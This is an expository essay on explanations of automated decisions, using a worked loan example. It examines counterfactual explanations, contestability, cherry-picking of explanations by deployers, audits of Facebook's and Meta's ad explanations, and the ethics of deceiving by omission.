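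The lender's first reply has another gap that matters more for reapplying. If Alice earns the extra €15,000 by changing employers, her time in the current job goes back to zero. She then has 11 + 0 − 4 = 7 points, as before, and the lender refuses her again. In a new job she would need €70,000, which gives 14 + 0 − 4 = 10. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe this as a general weakness of such advice, which often treats inputs as independent although changing one in real life tends to change others.

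If Alice challenges the refusal, she is arguing that she should already have qualified, so the €15,000 figure doesn't help her. She needs to see the data the lender used. Suppose she has moved from a listed postcode to an unlisted one and the lender still has her old address. Her correct score is 11, and the refusal was a mistake. An explanation that mentions only income would conceal this. Even the full calculation would need to state which postcode the lender had on file, as well as "lost 4 because your postcode is on our list".

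To check for discrimination, Alice would need the list of postcodes, the lender's evidence for it and its effect on other people, as well as the full calculation. An explanation of her own decision would not include that effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the lender refused 40 of the 55 people from listed postcodes who had at least 10 points before the penalty.

It follows that nobody can call an explanation complete without naming a purpose.

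### An experiment with song recommendations

Designers of consumer software often keep explanations short because they assume people won't read long ones. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested this assumption by separately varying an explanation's "soundness", meaning how true each part of it was, and its "completeness", meaning how much of the system it described. Completeness in this sense is relative to the system, not to anyone's purpose.

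The researchers built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 people. It found the 15 listeners whose tastes were closest to a participant's, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by other artists those listeners liked. Seventeen participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had chosen it.

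Each participant received one of four sets of explanations. All four included the same list of the inputs the recommender could use.

| Explanations | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and full | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree imitating the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
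| True but sparse | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Full but oversimplified | One-question tree imitating the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The imitation trees were surrogate models, so the less true explanations failed in the same way as the lender's surrogate. The researchers measured understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each participant made about the recommender from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

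Participants with true and full explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and most of those with medium explanations scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. The two groups with the fullest explanations correctly named an average of 5.5 of the song features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups. They also wrongly named fewer features that it did not use, 4.6 compared with 6.3.

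Accurate but incomplete explanations did not help much. Participants who saw samples of the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others, and they looked at the overview less when they had one. But oversimplifying damaged trust. One participant could not understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness but never energy. The group with complete but oversimplified explanations included the three people who trusted their explanations least, and they wrongly thought that the explanations were incomplete as well as inaccurate.

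With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be partly due to chance, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. The participants also had up to two hours, a researcher beside them and only a playlist at stake. The experiment is good evidence that shorter explanations aren't always clearer, but weak evidence about how much detail a refused applicant can use.

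What a system does not use can also be an important detail, because people guess at what an explanation leaves out. Every participant in the recommender study at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the list of inputs in front of them was complete. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. A loan applicant who has been ill might reasonably want the lender to state that it holds no medical information.

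### Overload and selection

More recently, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) also found that people can want a lot of detail even when it takes more mental effort. Its 32 participants preferred detailed explanations of the data used to train AI systems, and rated the systems as fairer and more trustworthy when they had them. Revealing the detail in steps, a common remedy for overload, did not effectively reduce the effort, though participants felt that they learned more. Their preference for detail does not prove that they used it well, and they may have felt that they learned more without actually doing so.

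Another remedy is to let recipients influence what the explanation includes. Lai and colleagues tried this with an AI system that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the words behind each judgement. In their first study, 118 participants indicated which words they considered relevant, and the researchers used a second model to predict their preferences for new reviews. The display then greyed out words that a participant would probably consider irrelevant. Participants felt that they understood the AI better and found it more useful, but the task demanded more of them and their judgements were no more accurate. They all saw the same 20 reviews, and two reviews accounted for many of the mistakes.

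In the second study, the researchers based the selection on what participants in the first study had marked as relevant. With randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and participants followed the AI in 31.5% of the cases where it was wrong, down from 44.4%. Changing the emphasis of the explanation produced these sizeable gains without deleting anything.

However, the success depended on the purpose. People were judging a film review, and for that a highlighted "this" or "to" is a distraction. An engineer checking whether the AI worked properly would consider its reliance on "this" the most important detail. Recipients' preferences are a poor guide to factors they do not expect. If the lender asked a panel of applicants what was relevant to a loan, they would presumably choose income and employment, and the display would grey out the postcode.

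Overload can therefore justify a short first page and a sensible order, but not withholding the remaining details from someone who asks for them. It is also a weak reason to leave out a single sentence about a postcode.

### What it takes to overturn a decision

Researchers have long recommended explanations as a way to contest decisions, that is, to challenge them as wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a refusal. They assume the lender wants to follow those standards.

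Approve if p(x) > τ

Here p(x) is the true probability that an applicant with details x will repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender cannot observe p(x), so it uses a model's estimate. It also relies on the details in its files, which may be wrong. A decision is wrong by the lender's own standards if the lender would have decided differently using the true probability and the true details.

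An explanation might reveal a mistake by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the records of 1,000 credit applicants in Germany and looked for small changes that would have turned refusals into approvals. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. It is odd that asking for more would help, and such similar applications should surely get the same answer, though perhaps the model should have refused both.

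In an example adapted from one in their proofs, a lender uses a 50% threshold for the estimated chance of repaying. One applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender refuses. A very similar applicant's true chance is 26%, the model estimates 52%, and the lender approves. The explanation correctly shows that the lender treats two near-identical people differently. One of the decisions must be wrong, but the first applicant cannot tell from the explanation that it is the other person's approval.

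Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this limit applies to counterfactual explanations and to Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. Combined with sound common sense, these methods can show at most that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant's case. LIME can show only that the model's probabilities are off somewhere nearby, and every nearby decision may be right even then. Since most models make errors somewhere, such findings give the lender little reason to change its decision about one person.

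The German example illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often such oddities occur. The researchers deliberately let the tree grow without limit, and it was 68% accurate. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, because 70% of the people in the data were good risks.

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose Alice's lender trained 100 such models, and 30 would approve her while 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. The smaller share is therefore a minimum estimate of how often this way of building models gets her case wrong.

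If Alice proves that the lender has her old address, and the correct one would have given her 11 points, the refusal was wrong. The lender could dispute this only by doubting its own rule. To find errors in her data, she needs to see what the lender recorded and test what the system would have decided with the correct data.

Facts that a system ignored may justify overruling its decision. A school's software might flag a student for cheating, correctly by its own criteria, even though her drafts and handwritten notes show she wrote the essay herself. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, taking extra information into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the software cannot process her notes, so she has to persuade a person that they matter.

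The evidence from disagreeing models seems weaker than the other two. It shows that the outcome depended partly on luck, but if Alice is a bad risk, the 30 approvals are the mistakes. Huang and Grote's paper usefully distinguishes evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence enough to overturn a decision. A 30–70 split among the models is surely enough for a review, but it would be strange to treat it as proof that Alice should get the loan.

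### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error, so they are more hopeful about counterfactuals. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could by itself justify demanding that an employer reconsider. They also discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. The relevant counterfactual for him would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work.

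This is consistent with the proofs about errors "somewhere nearby", because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside and measure decisions against the lender's own aims. A list of postcodes that predicts unpaid loans well involves no error by those standards, but Alice might still have a strong objection to it. To make that objection, she needs the sentence "at an unlisted address you would have had 11 points", because it shows that her postcode decided the outcome.

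The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote observe that the counterfactuals that help people reapply are mostly different from those that help them contest a decision, since people can change their income but not their race or age. Postcodes are an exception, because an applicant can move and can also object to the use of their postcode. A lender that may choose among many true counterfactuals can pick one that suits its own interests.

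Several prohibited factors may also act together. A system might reject a Black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have been accepted as a white man. Checking one factor at a time would miss this. With n yes-or-no factors, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check: 7 for three factors and 1,023 for ten.

An explanation can also help someone find facts that justify overruling a decision. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's system predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Once he knows the prediction depended on his diet, he can explain why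 it probably does not apply to him, but he needs a good deal of medical knowledge to do so.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the system, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Alice could ask what would have happened at her new address without waiting for the lender to volunteer it. For simple errors in the data, they recommend showing people their records and asking whether they are correct, which takes less work. Much of what makes an explanation complete enough to contest a decision is thus information about the person's own case rather than a description of the system.

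### When a deployer may withhold details

Deployers also have reasons to withhold details that are clearly important. A good reason might justify saying nothing about them, disclosing them only to a regulator, or telling the recipient that something has been left out.

A notice that some details were left out is easy to add and can prevent false conclusions. "Other factors also counted, which we do not disclose" would stop Alice from assuming that the lender would refuse anyone with her income and time in the job, though it would not help her find an error such as a wrong address. In a workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt propose warning labels that state an explanation's limits and what it is not for. The lender's label might read, "This letter explains how to qualify in future but does not list everything that counted against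 you."

**Gaming** is the worry that people who know a rule will exploit it. Alice could gain 4 points by giving a friend's address in an unlisted postcode, without becoming any more likely to repay. Earning more would presumably make her more likely to repay, so the lender loses little by disclosing that income counts. This argument for withholding details is strongest for inputs that people can easily fake or change, and even then the lender could ask for proof of address. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adapt to a known rule, so disclosure can increase inequality.

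This might justify giving the full list of postcodes only to a regulator. It hardly justifies hiding from Alice that her own postcode counted against her, since telling her would reveal only one entry. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where a cheat who learns what gave him away will avoid it next time. But if a ride-hailing company suspends an honest driver by mistake, he cannot answer the accusation without knowing what it is. The company could tell him what it suspects and which trips are in question, and show its detection method to a regulator.

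**Trade secrets** raise the question of how much to disclose. Weller warns that making all code and data public would remove the incentive to develop private systems. Huang and Grote note that someone with enough answers from a model can reconstruct it. A competitor who knew the three inputs to a rule as simple as the lender's could reconstruct it from only four scores.

- No income, no time in the job, unlisted postcode: 0 points
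- The same with €10,000 of income: 2 points
- The same as the first with one year in the job: 1 point
- The same as the first with a listed postcode: −4 points

Finding the whole list of postcodes would take one question per postcode, and working out a model with several hundred inputs would take far more than four questions. Limiting each applicant to a few questions would therefore protect a complex model fairly well, unless many applicants pooled their answers. A lender with a valuable model has a reasonable case for showing the whole model only to a regulator or a court, but a much weaker case for withholding Alice's own data and the factors that decided her application. In reply to objections about cost and secrecy, Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a deployer that cannot support challenges perhaps should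 not automate the decision.

**Other people's privacy** matters most when Alice wants to check for discrimination, because much of the evidence is about other applicants. The most persuasive comparison would be a real person very like her who got the loan, but identifying him could reveal his income. The lender can usually give totals instead, such as 40 refusals among the 55 people from listed postcodes who otherwise had enough points. If only two people from a postcode applied, even totals could expose them, so a regulator should examine the records for Alice. Other applicants' privacy is not a reason to hide Alice's own record from her.

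### The road network

The example of six drivers slowed down by accurate information is a different kind of challenge, because it involves no cheating, secrets or private data. Weller takes it from Kelly's work on Braess's paradox, the discovery that adding a road to a network can slow all the traffic on it.

The drivers travel from a start to a finish through either U or V. The delay on each road depends on x, the number of cars using it.

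| Road | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start to U | 10x |
| U to finish | x + 50 |
| Start to V | x + 50 |
| V to finish | 10x |
| U to V | x + 10 |

At first nobody knows about the road from U to V. Three drivers go each way, and each has a delay of 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83. Then they all learn about the road. A driver who had gone through U tries it and takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which saves him 2. But he is now the fourth car on the road from V to the finish, so the drivers coming through V take 53 + 40 = 93. One of them also switches to the new road and takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Two cars now use each of the three routes, every driver takes 92, and anyone who switched alone would take at least 93.

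In a variation, there is a 50% chance that roadworks add 30 to the delay between U and V. If nobody knows whether the works are under way, the expected extra delay is 15, so the road is not worth using and everyone's trip takes 83. If everyone knows, trips take 83 when there are works and 92 when there are none, an average of 87.5.

The example proves that faithful information can harm everyone who receives it. The harm arises because the drivers compete for the same roads. By contrast, Alice's lender approves everyone with 10 points, so one applicant's success does not reduce another's chances. The drivers are more like applicants to a university with a fixed number of places. If every rejected applicant took the same advice to do an extra internship, they would all do more work, but the university would admit no more of them than before.

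Even in the drivers' case, the authorities could solve the problem without secrecy by telling everyone that the road from U to V exists and closing it. Each driver's trip would take 83, as before, and the drivers would know why.

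## Choosing among true explanations

Even a lender with no reason for secrecy has to decide what to write in Alice's letter. The refusal has many true explanations, and most of them would fit in a sentence. Her next step depends on which one the lender picks.

### One refusal, many explanations

Any of three single changes would have got Alice her loan, and so would many combinations of changes. With €10,000 more income and one more year in her job, she would have had 10 + 4 − 4 = 10 points. With €5,000 more income and two more years, she would have had 9 + 5 − 4 = 10. Software that searches for counterfactual explanations therefore needs a way to rank them. Common criteria are sparsity (how few inputs change), proximity (how small the changes are overall) and plausibility (how closely the altered applicant resembles real people).

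These criteria often favour different explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives a toy example of a 25-year-old earning €25,000 who would have got a different decision if they had earned €40,000 more and been ten years older, or if they had been 45 years older with the same income. The second explanation is better on sparsity because it changes only one input, while the first is better on proximity because the overall change is smaller.

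Even one program with one criterion can give different explanations for the same decision, because many programs search at random and stop early. One method in the DiCE software swaps in values from other people's records, first changing one input and then more, until the decision changes. A different random starting point can lead to a different explanation.

Feature attributions also vary, as SHAP and LIME differed on the diabetes patient's body mass index. Alice's scores of +8, +3 and −4 count from zero, but a lender could compare her with other applicants instead. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) cites US guidance that suggests two comparisons, with applicants who only just passed and with all applicants. Suppose the lender's averages are as follows.

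| | Income | Time in job | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| Average applicant who just passed | 7 | 4 | −0.4 |
| Average of all applicants | 13 | 5 | −0.4 |

Compared with people who just passed, Alice falls furthest short on her postcode, by 3.6 points, and her income is above that group's average. Her largest shortfall against all applicants is income, at 5 points. Both comparisons are correct, but the main reason differs depending on which group she is compared with.

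The lender's choice of model also determines which explanations will be true. Suppose the lender had tested another rule, which deducts 4 points for renting, and it predicted repayment exactly as well as the postcode rule. If Alice rents, the lender would refuse her under either rule, but for different reasons. Only the rule the lender uses can truly explain her refusal, but it could have chosen either one without losing accuracy.

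### Guardian or interested party

Barocas and colleagues call counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons "feature-highlighting explanations" because both pick out a few inputs and withhold the rest. They worry about the power this gives the decision maker, which has to judge what is best for the recipient. Even a benevolent decision maker acts as the recipient's guardian, and it could instead use this power to serve itself.

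They illustrate this with interest rates. Suppose Alice's lender charges 12% to applicants with at least 10 points and 7% to those with at least 14. It could truthfully tell her that €15,000 more income would have got her a loan, or that €35,000 more would have got her the cheaper one, since 15 + 3 − 4 = 14. The lender might steer her towards the rate it thinks is right for her, or towards the one that earns it the most. The 7% rate would save her €500 a year on a €10,000 loan, but if she hears only about the 12% loan, she may not realise that a cheaper one exists.

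Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about Alice's health, family and plans to choose the advice that suits her, and collecting that information would intrude on the autonomy that the explanation should protect. The lender could instead offer several explanations or let her try out changes herself, but that could expose the model.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are more pessimistic about whom explanations serve. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for human agency, and strengthening the decision maker's authority. They argue that automated explanations serve only the last of these well. A judge who has to write down her reasons may decide more carefully, but generating an explanation after software has refused Alice does not change the decision. This seems too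 strong, because people design the software. The lender's staff might hesitate to penalise postcodes if they knew that every affected applicant would be told. But that pressure disappears if they can choose an explanation that omits the penalty.

### Four assumptions

According to Barocas and colleagues, feature-highlighting explanations are useful only under four assumptions, and each of them can fail for Alice.

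One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Alice cannot simply set her income to €55,000. If she changes employers, her time in the job resets. If she waits for a raise, her time in the job grows and she needs less income than the letter says. After one more year an extra €10,000 would be enough, and after two years €5,000.

Which of two changes counts as smaller can depend on whose data the lender uses. To compare euros with years, software needs an exchange rate, which it usually derives from the spread of values in the lender's records. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender for which a year in the job is equivalent to €5,000 of income, and a competitor for which it is equivalent to €10,000. At the first rate, Alice's shortfalls of €15,000 and three years are equal. At the second, €15,000 is equivalent to only a year and a half, so the software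 would recommend more income. Neither rate reflects how hard it would be for Alice to earn more, and the same raise may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another.

The explanation also has to fit the rest of the recipient's life. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance should probably not turn it down to build up years with her current employer. A higher income would help Alice in many ways besides getting the loan, so she might prefer to pursue it even if waiting were easier.

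The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same, that every step in the recommended direction improves the applicant's chances, and that the only possible outputs are yes and no. Lenders regularly retrain their models. If Alice waits three years and the pass mark rises to 12, her 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 points will no longer be enough. Some legal scholars have proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep, which would protect her from a change of model but not from badly chosen advice. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone told to stay longer could overshoot. The yes-or-no assumption fails in the case of the two interest rates.

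Wherever one of these assumptions fails, somebody has to make a judgement, usually the decision maker. Barocas and colleagues think the decision maker should at least disclose how it generates explanations. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of lawyers and some financial advisers to act in their clients' best interests. People let a lawyer choose for them because of that duty, which lenders don't have. The proposal is attractive, but a court could enforce the duty only if it could tell when a lender had chosen an explanation improperly.

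### A definition of cherry-picking

The paper on cherry-picking offers a precise test for counterfactuals. In its main example, Bob makes loan decisions using a model that considers income, gender and years worked. He refuses an applicant and tells her that she would have qualified with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds, so his explanation was true and useful. But she would also have qualified if she had been male. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, yet he gave the one with two changes and withheld the one with only one, to avoid revealing that gender affected the decision.

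The definition has three ingredients.

E(x) = the admissible explanations: everything that the provider's explanation methods produce for person x from the models it considers

u(x, e) = the utility of explanation e for person x: how good it is by the provider's actual criterion

rank(e) = the place of e when the explanations in E(x) run from highest to lowest utility, with a fixed rule for breaking ties

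**An explanation e in E(x) is cherry-picked if rank(e) > 1.**

Suppose the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000. Utility is minus the number of changes, so fewer changes are better. Each row below describes an applicant the model would have accepted.

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Contract | Age | Changes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 |
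| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 |

B, C and D each involve three changes, and their order in the list breaks the tie. Any answer except A is cherry-picked. A provider who wanted to leave gender out would have to give B or C.

The result depends heavily on the criterion. If the provider had used proximity, with every input converted to a common scale, C would have come first at a distance of 1.025, just ahead of A at 1.044. Proximity is a respectable criterion, so a provider that gives C may be following an honest rule. It may also have picked C after seeing the candidates and then named a rule that fits. The paper uses the word "omittance" for leaving out of the stated procedure something that influenced the choice, such as the true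 criterion or a discarded set of results.

Motive is not part of the definition of cherry-picking. An adviser who skips the top-ranked explanation out of kindness, to offer a more practical one, is still cherry-picking. A lender that faithfully follows a bad criterion is not, and the paper assumes that the criterion is sound. This assumption matters for Alice. Under a fewest-changes rule, the explanations about her income, time in the job and postcode all tie at one change. A lender that breaks ties by putting income first would therefore never mention her postcode, yet it would not be cherry-picking. The paper treats frequent ties as a sign that a criterion is too blunt, which is surely right here.

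### What an auditor can detect

The researchers tested detection on Adult, a dataset of census records. They simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. DiCE, run from ten random starting points, produced ten candidate explanations for each person. The auditor used the code and the stated criterion to check whether the provider had given the best candidate.

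The first ten cases were enough to expose the provider when it claimed to use proximity. When it claimed to use sparsity, nothing looked wrong in the first ten cases, but in 8 of the first 100 the provider gave an explanation with more changes than necessary. Sparsity is a whole number and produces many ties, so the selection often could not be detected.

These figures give a rough idea of how many cases an auditor needs to check. If 8% of cases reveal the problem, a random sample of ten will miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. A sample of 36 brings that below 5%. An auditor with full access can therefore do reasonably well if she checks more than a handful of cases and the provider has told the truth about its procedure.

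An auditor with less access may have to rely on average quality scores. Researchers compared 100 pairs of runs of DiCE, a program that generates explanations, on decisions about the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any input and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted explanations scored better on sparsity, which means changing fewer inputs, in 25 of the pairs. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and a narrower search can keep it from making pointless changes. A good score is therefore no evidence that the provider withheld nothing.

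The auditor could look beyond the quality scores and count how many of the 500 explanations mention sex. If none did, she would have good reason to ask why, although the provider might answer that it leaves out factors people cannot change. If she could run the model, she could also test directly whether sex affected the decisions.

Applicants who pool their letters have much less to go on. If they know the criterion, they can prove cherry-picking by finding one better explanation, but can rule it out only by checking every admissible one. The paper proves that, without limits on the possible models, methods and criteria, they cannot tell whether the lender cherry-picked. They have a chance if the lender says it uses a simple model. Under a points rule like Alice's, more income either always helps or always hurts. If the lender advises some applicants to earn more than €50,000 and others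 to earn less, the letters cannot all come from such a rule.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Because detection is limited, the paper concludes that procedures fixed in advance protect better than later checks. A provider should disclose its models, methods, criterion and settings, including the random starting points. It should also state its computing limit in search steps rather than minutes. Where randomness is unavoidable, a policy should determine the starting points so that the provider cannot try several and keep the one it likes. Industries such as banking could agree on common standards, which would leave each lender fewer choices.

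Reproducing an explanation proves that the stated procedure could have generated it, but does not rule out that the provider tried other procedures first. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring lenders to file their procedures before using them on applicants.

The experiments cover one dataset and mostly one program with an unusually loose search, so the figures of 8 and 25 in 100 may not hold elsewhere. An auditor could work out every relevant explanation by hand for a rule as simple as the one Alice's lender uses. But the case for fixing the procedure does not depend on those figures, because a criterion does not limit a provider's choice if the provider can pick the criterion after seeing the candidates.

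### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

In 2014, Facebook introduced a button that shows people why they are seeing an ad. An ad reaches someone after Facebook infers things about its users, the advertiser specifies an audience, and an automated auction matches ads to people in that audience. At first, the explanation covered only the advertiser's choice of audience.

In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and others tested the button in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded 26,173 ads and their explanations. The researchers also bought ads aimed at these volunteers, so they knew what a correct explanation for those ads would contain. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

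In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people with two or three specified characteristics. Facebook's explanations never showed more than one of them, although the volunteers had them all. When both characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 explanations named the more common one. For example, the explanation for an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games. When the types differed, Facebook appeared to prefer demographic facts, then interests, then the advertiser's contact lists, then behaviour.

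In an article republished by Stuff, Oana Goga, one of the researchers, described an ad that targeted specific people mainly by their email addresses, and secondarily by their interests in photography and Facebook. The recipients learned only that they were interested in Facebook, like 1.3 billion other users. This was true, but it was the least informative of the three reasons and hid that the advertiser had their email addresses.

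The explanations made similar omissions when an advertiser used information from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. They named the broker but not the information, which could be a person's income or net worth. When an advertiser excluded people with some characteristic, the explanation did not mention it. The explanations could also be inaccurate. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation said that the advertiser might want to reach people in the recipient's area. Andreou and colleagues did not think that Facebook was misleading people on purpose.

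Thirty-five acquaintances are not a representative sample of Facebook's users, but a few clear cases are enough to prove that the explanations were incomplete. The rule about common characteristics is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the results. If they were right, a sensitive characteristic could go unmentioned whenever the advertiser had also specified a common one. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it aimed to catch malicious advertisers when reviewing ads before publication. Such a review may stop some harmful ads, but it does not tell recipients why they see the ads that pass.

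### What Meta shows now

Meta has since changed the tool considerably. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced that the tool would also list topics from a person's activity, on and off Meta's services, that "may inform" the machine learning models behind the ads. By April 2025 Meta had extended this to several parts of Instagram. The explanation now includes the platform's own decisions, but "may" leaves open whether a topic affected the ad in question. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising*, Meta engineers Cai, Shenoy and Gupta (2023) describe the difficulty of explaining models that are extremely complex and make nonintuitive connections between what people do and the ads they see.

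Advertisers now specify less about their audience and can leave the choice to Meta's AI, in which case a truthful account of the advertiser's choices contains almost nothing. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 participants in the United States. Among ads for plainly local things, such as events or houses for sale, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States. Those reasons do not explain why an ad for a local event reached people nearby. Castleman and Korolova suspect that AI targeting is responsible, but they could not confirm this because Meta does not disclose which ads use AI targeting.

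They also randomly assigned some participants to tell Facebook that they wanted to see fewer ads about parenting or weight control. The share of parenting ads fell from 16% to 14% in this group and rose from 13% to 19% in the comparison group, but neither this difference nor the one for weight control was statistically significant. Only 74 people used the setting across both topics, so it may well have had a modest effect that the study could not detect. Most explanations on the remaining parenting and weight-control ads were also generic, so they were little help whether or not the setting worked.

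The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, requires online platforms to give people "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see an ad. Very large platforms must also keep a public archive of ads that includes the main parameters for targeting or excluding particular groups.

In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) checked 48,511 explanations that users in Germany had received up to March 2025. Facebook and Instagram did much better than Facebook had in 2018. Their explanations named specific ages, places and interests, and Instagram listed the advertiser's choices separately from Meta's own inferences. But when an advertiser used a customer list, neither platform said whether it had matched people by email address, phone number or name. When an advertiser wanted people similar to its existing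 customers, neither platform identified the group it had started from.

Benzaamia and colleagues rated nearly 99% of Facebook's explanatory statements as precise, but they counted a statement as precise if it gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24", regardless of how much that value mattered. About 89% of the statements concerned demographics, time or location. A Facebook user can therefore receive several precise statements and still not learn which factors decided the outcome.

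YouTube's explanations were mostly vague, and one experiment suggests that they were also selective. Four new profiles with different privacy settings ran the same searches, and 11 ads appeared for all four. The profile with personalisation and search history switched on was told that its search terms were a factor. The other profiles were told only about the time of day and their general location. Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that YouTube probably used the search terms in every case but disclosed this only to some users. They doubt that the platforms' current explanations satisfy the law. One difficulty is that the Act refers to "main" parameters but gives no way to rank them, so in practice each platform decides which ones are main.

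### When selection serves the recipient

Selecting among true explanations is not wrong in itself. In the film-review experiment, a well-chosen emphasis helped people judge more accurately. To tell whether a selection serves the recipient, it helps to know who set the criterion and whether they set it before they knew the answer.

Suppose Alice tells the lender that she owns her flat, will not move and hopes to reapply in a year. The lender replies that she will qualify if she stays in her job and gets a €10,000 raise, since 10 + 4 − 4 = 10. The reply omits her postcode because of a criterion that Alice set for her own purposes. If she then asks whether her address counted, she changes the criterion after hearing the answer, but this does no harm because she only learns more. Only the party that could gain from hiding something needs to commit to a criterion in advance.

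Fixing the criterion in advance is not enough if the deployer sets it alone. Facebook's explanations in 2018 seem to have followed a consistent rule that favoured common characteristics over revealing ones, so nobody needed to pick a convenient reason for each ad. A regulator could instead have required each explanation to name the characteristic that narrowed the audience most. Recipients would then have read about photography rather than video games. That rule would have weaknesses too, since a recipient might care more about a common characteristic. Andreou and colleagues point out that a political leaning may be more common than playing tennis but also more sensitive.

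Letting recipients choose the criterion avoids some of these disputes, but Alice would hardly think to ask about a list of postcodes. The lender would first have to name every input that counted against her, then let her choose which ones to have explained.

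## How leaving something out deceives

If the lender's letter to Alice mentions only that her income was too low, it is true, but she will probably conclude from it, falsely, that nothing else counted against her. Whether the lender has lied, deceived her or merely withheld information depends on distinctions that both philosophers and courts have had to draw.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

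According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false with the intention that the other person believe it. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. Under this definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying, because they believe what they say.

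By this definition, "lies of omission" are not lies, because a lie needs a statement. Some psychologists define lying more broadly, to include withholding information in order to deceive.

A person can deceive without saying anything false, or anything at all. In one of Immanuel Kant's examples, a man who wants to catch a thief packs a bag as though he were going on holiday. Deception does have to succeed, however, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but does not deceive anyone.

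People can also deceive with the truth. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In her 2012 book on lying and misleading, the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses President Clinton's famous statement that "there is no improper relationship". He chose the present tense so that people would believe there had never been one.

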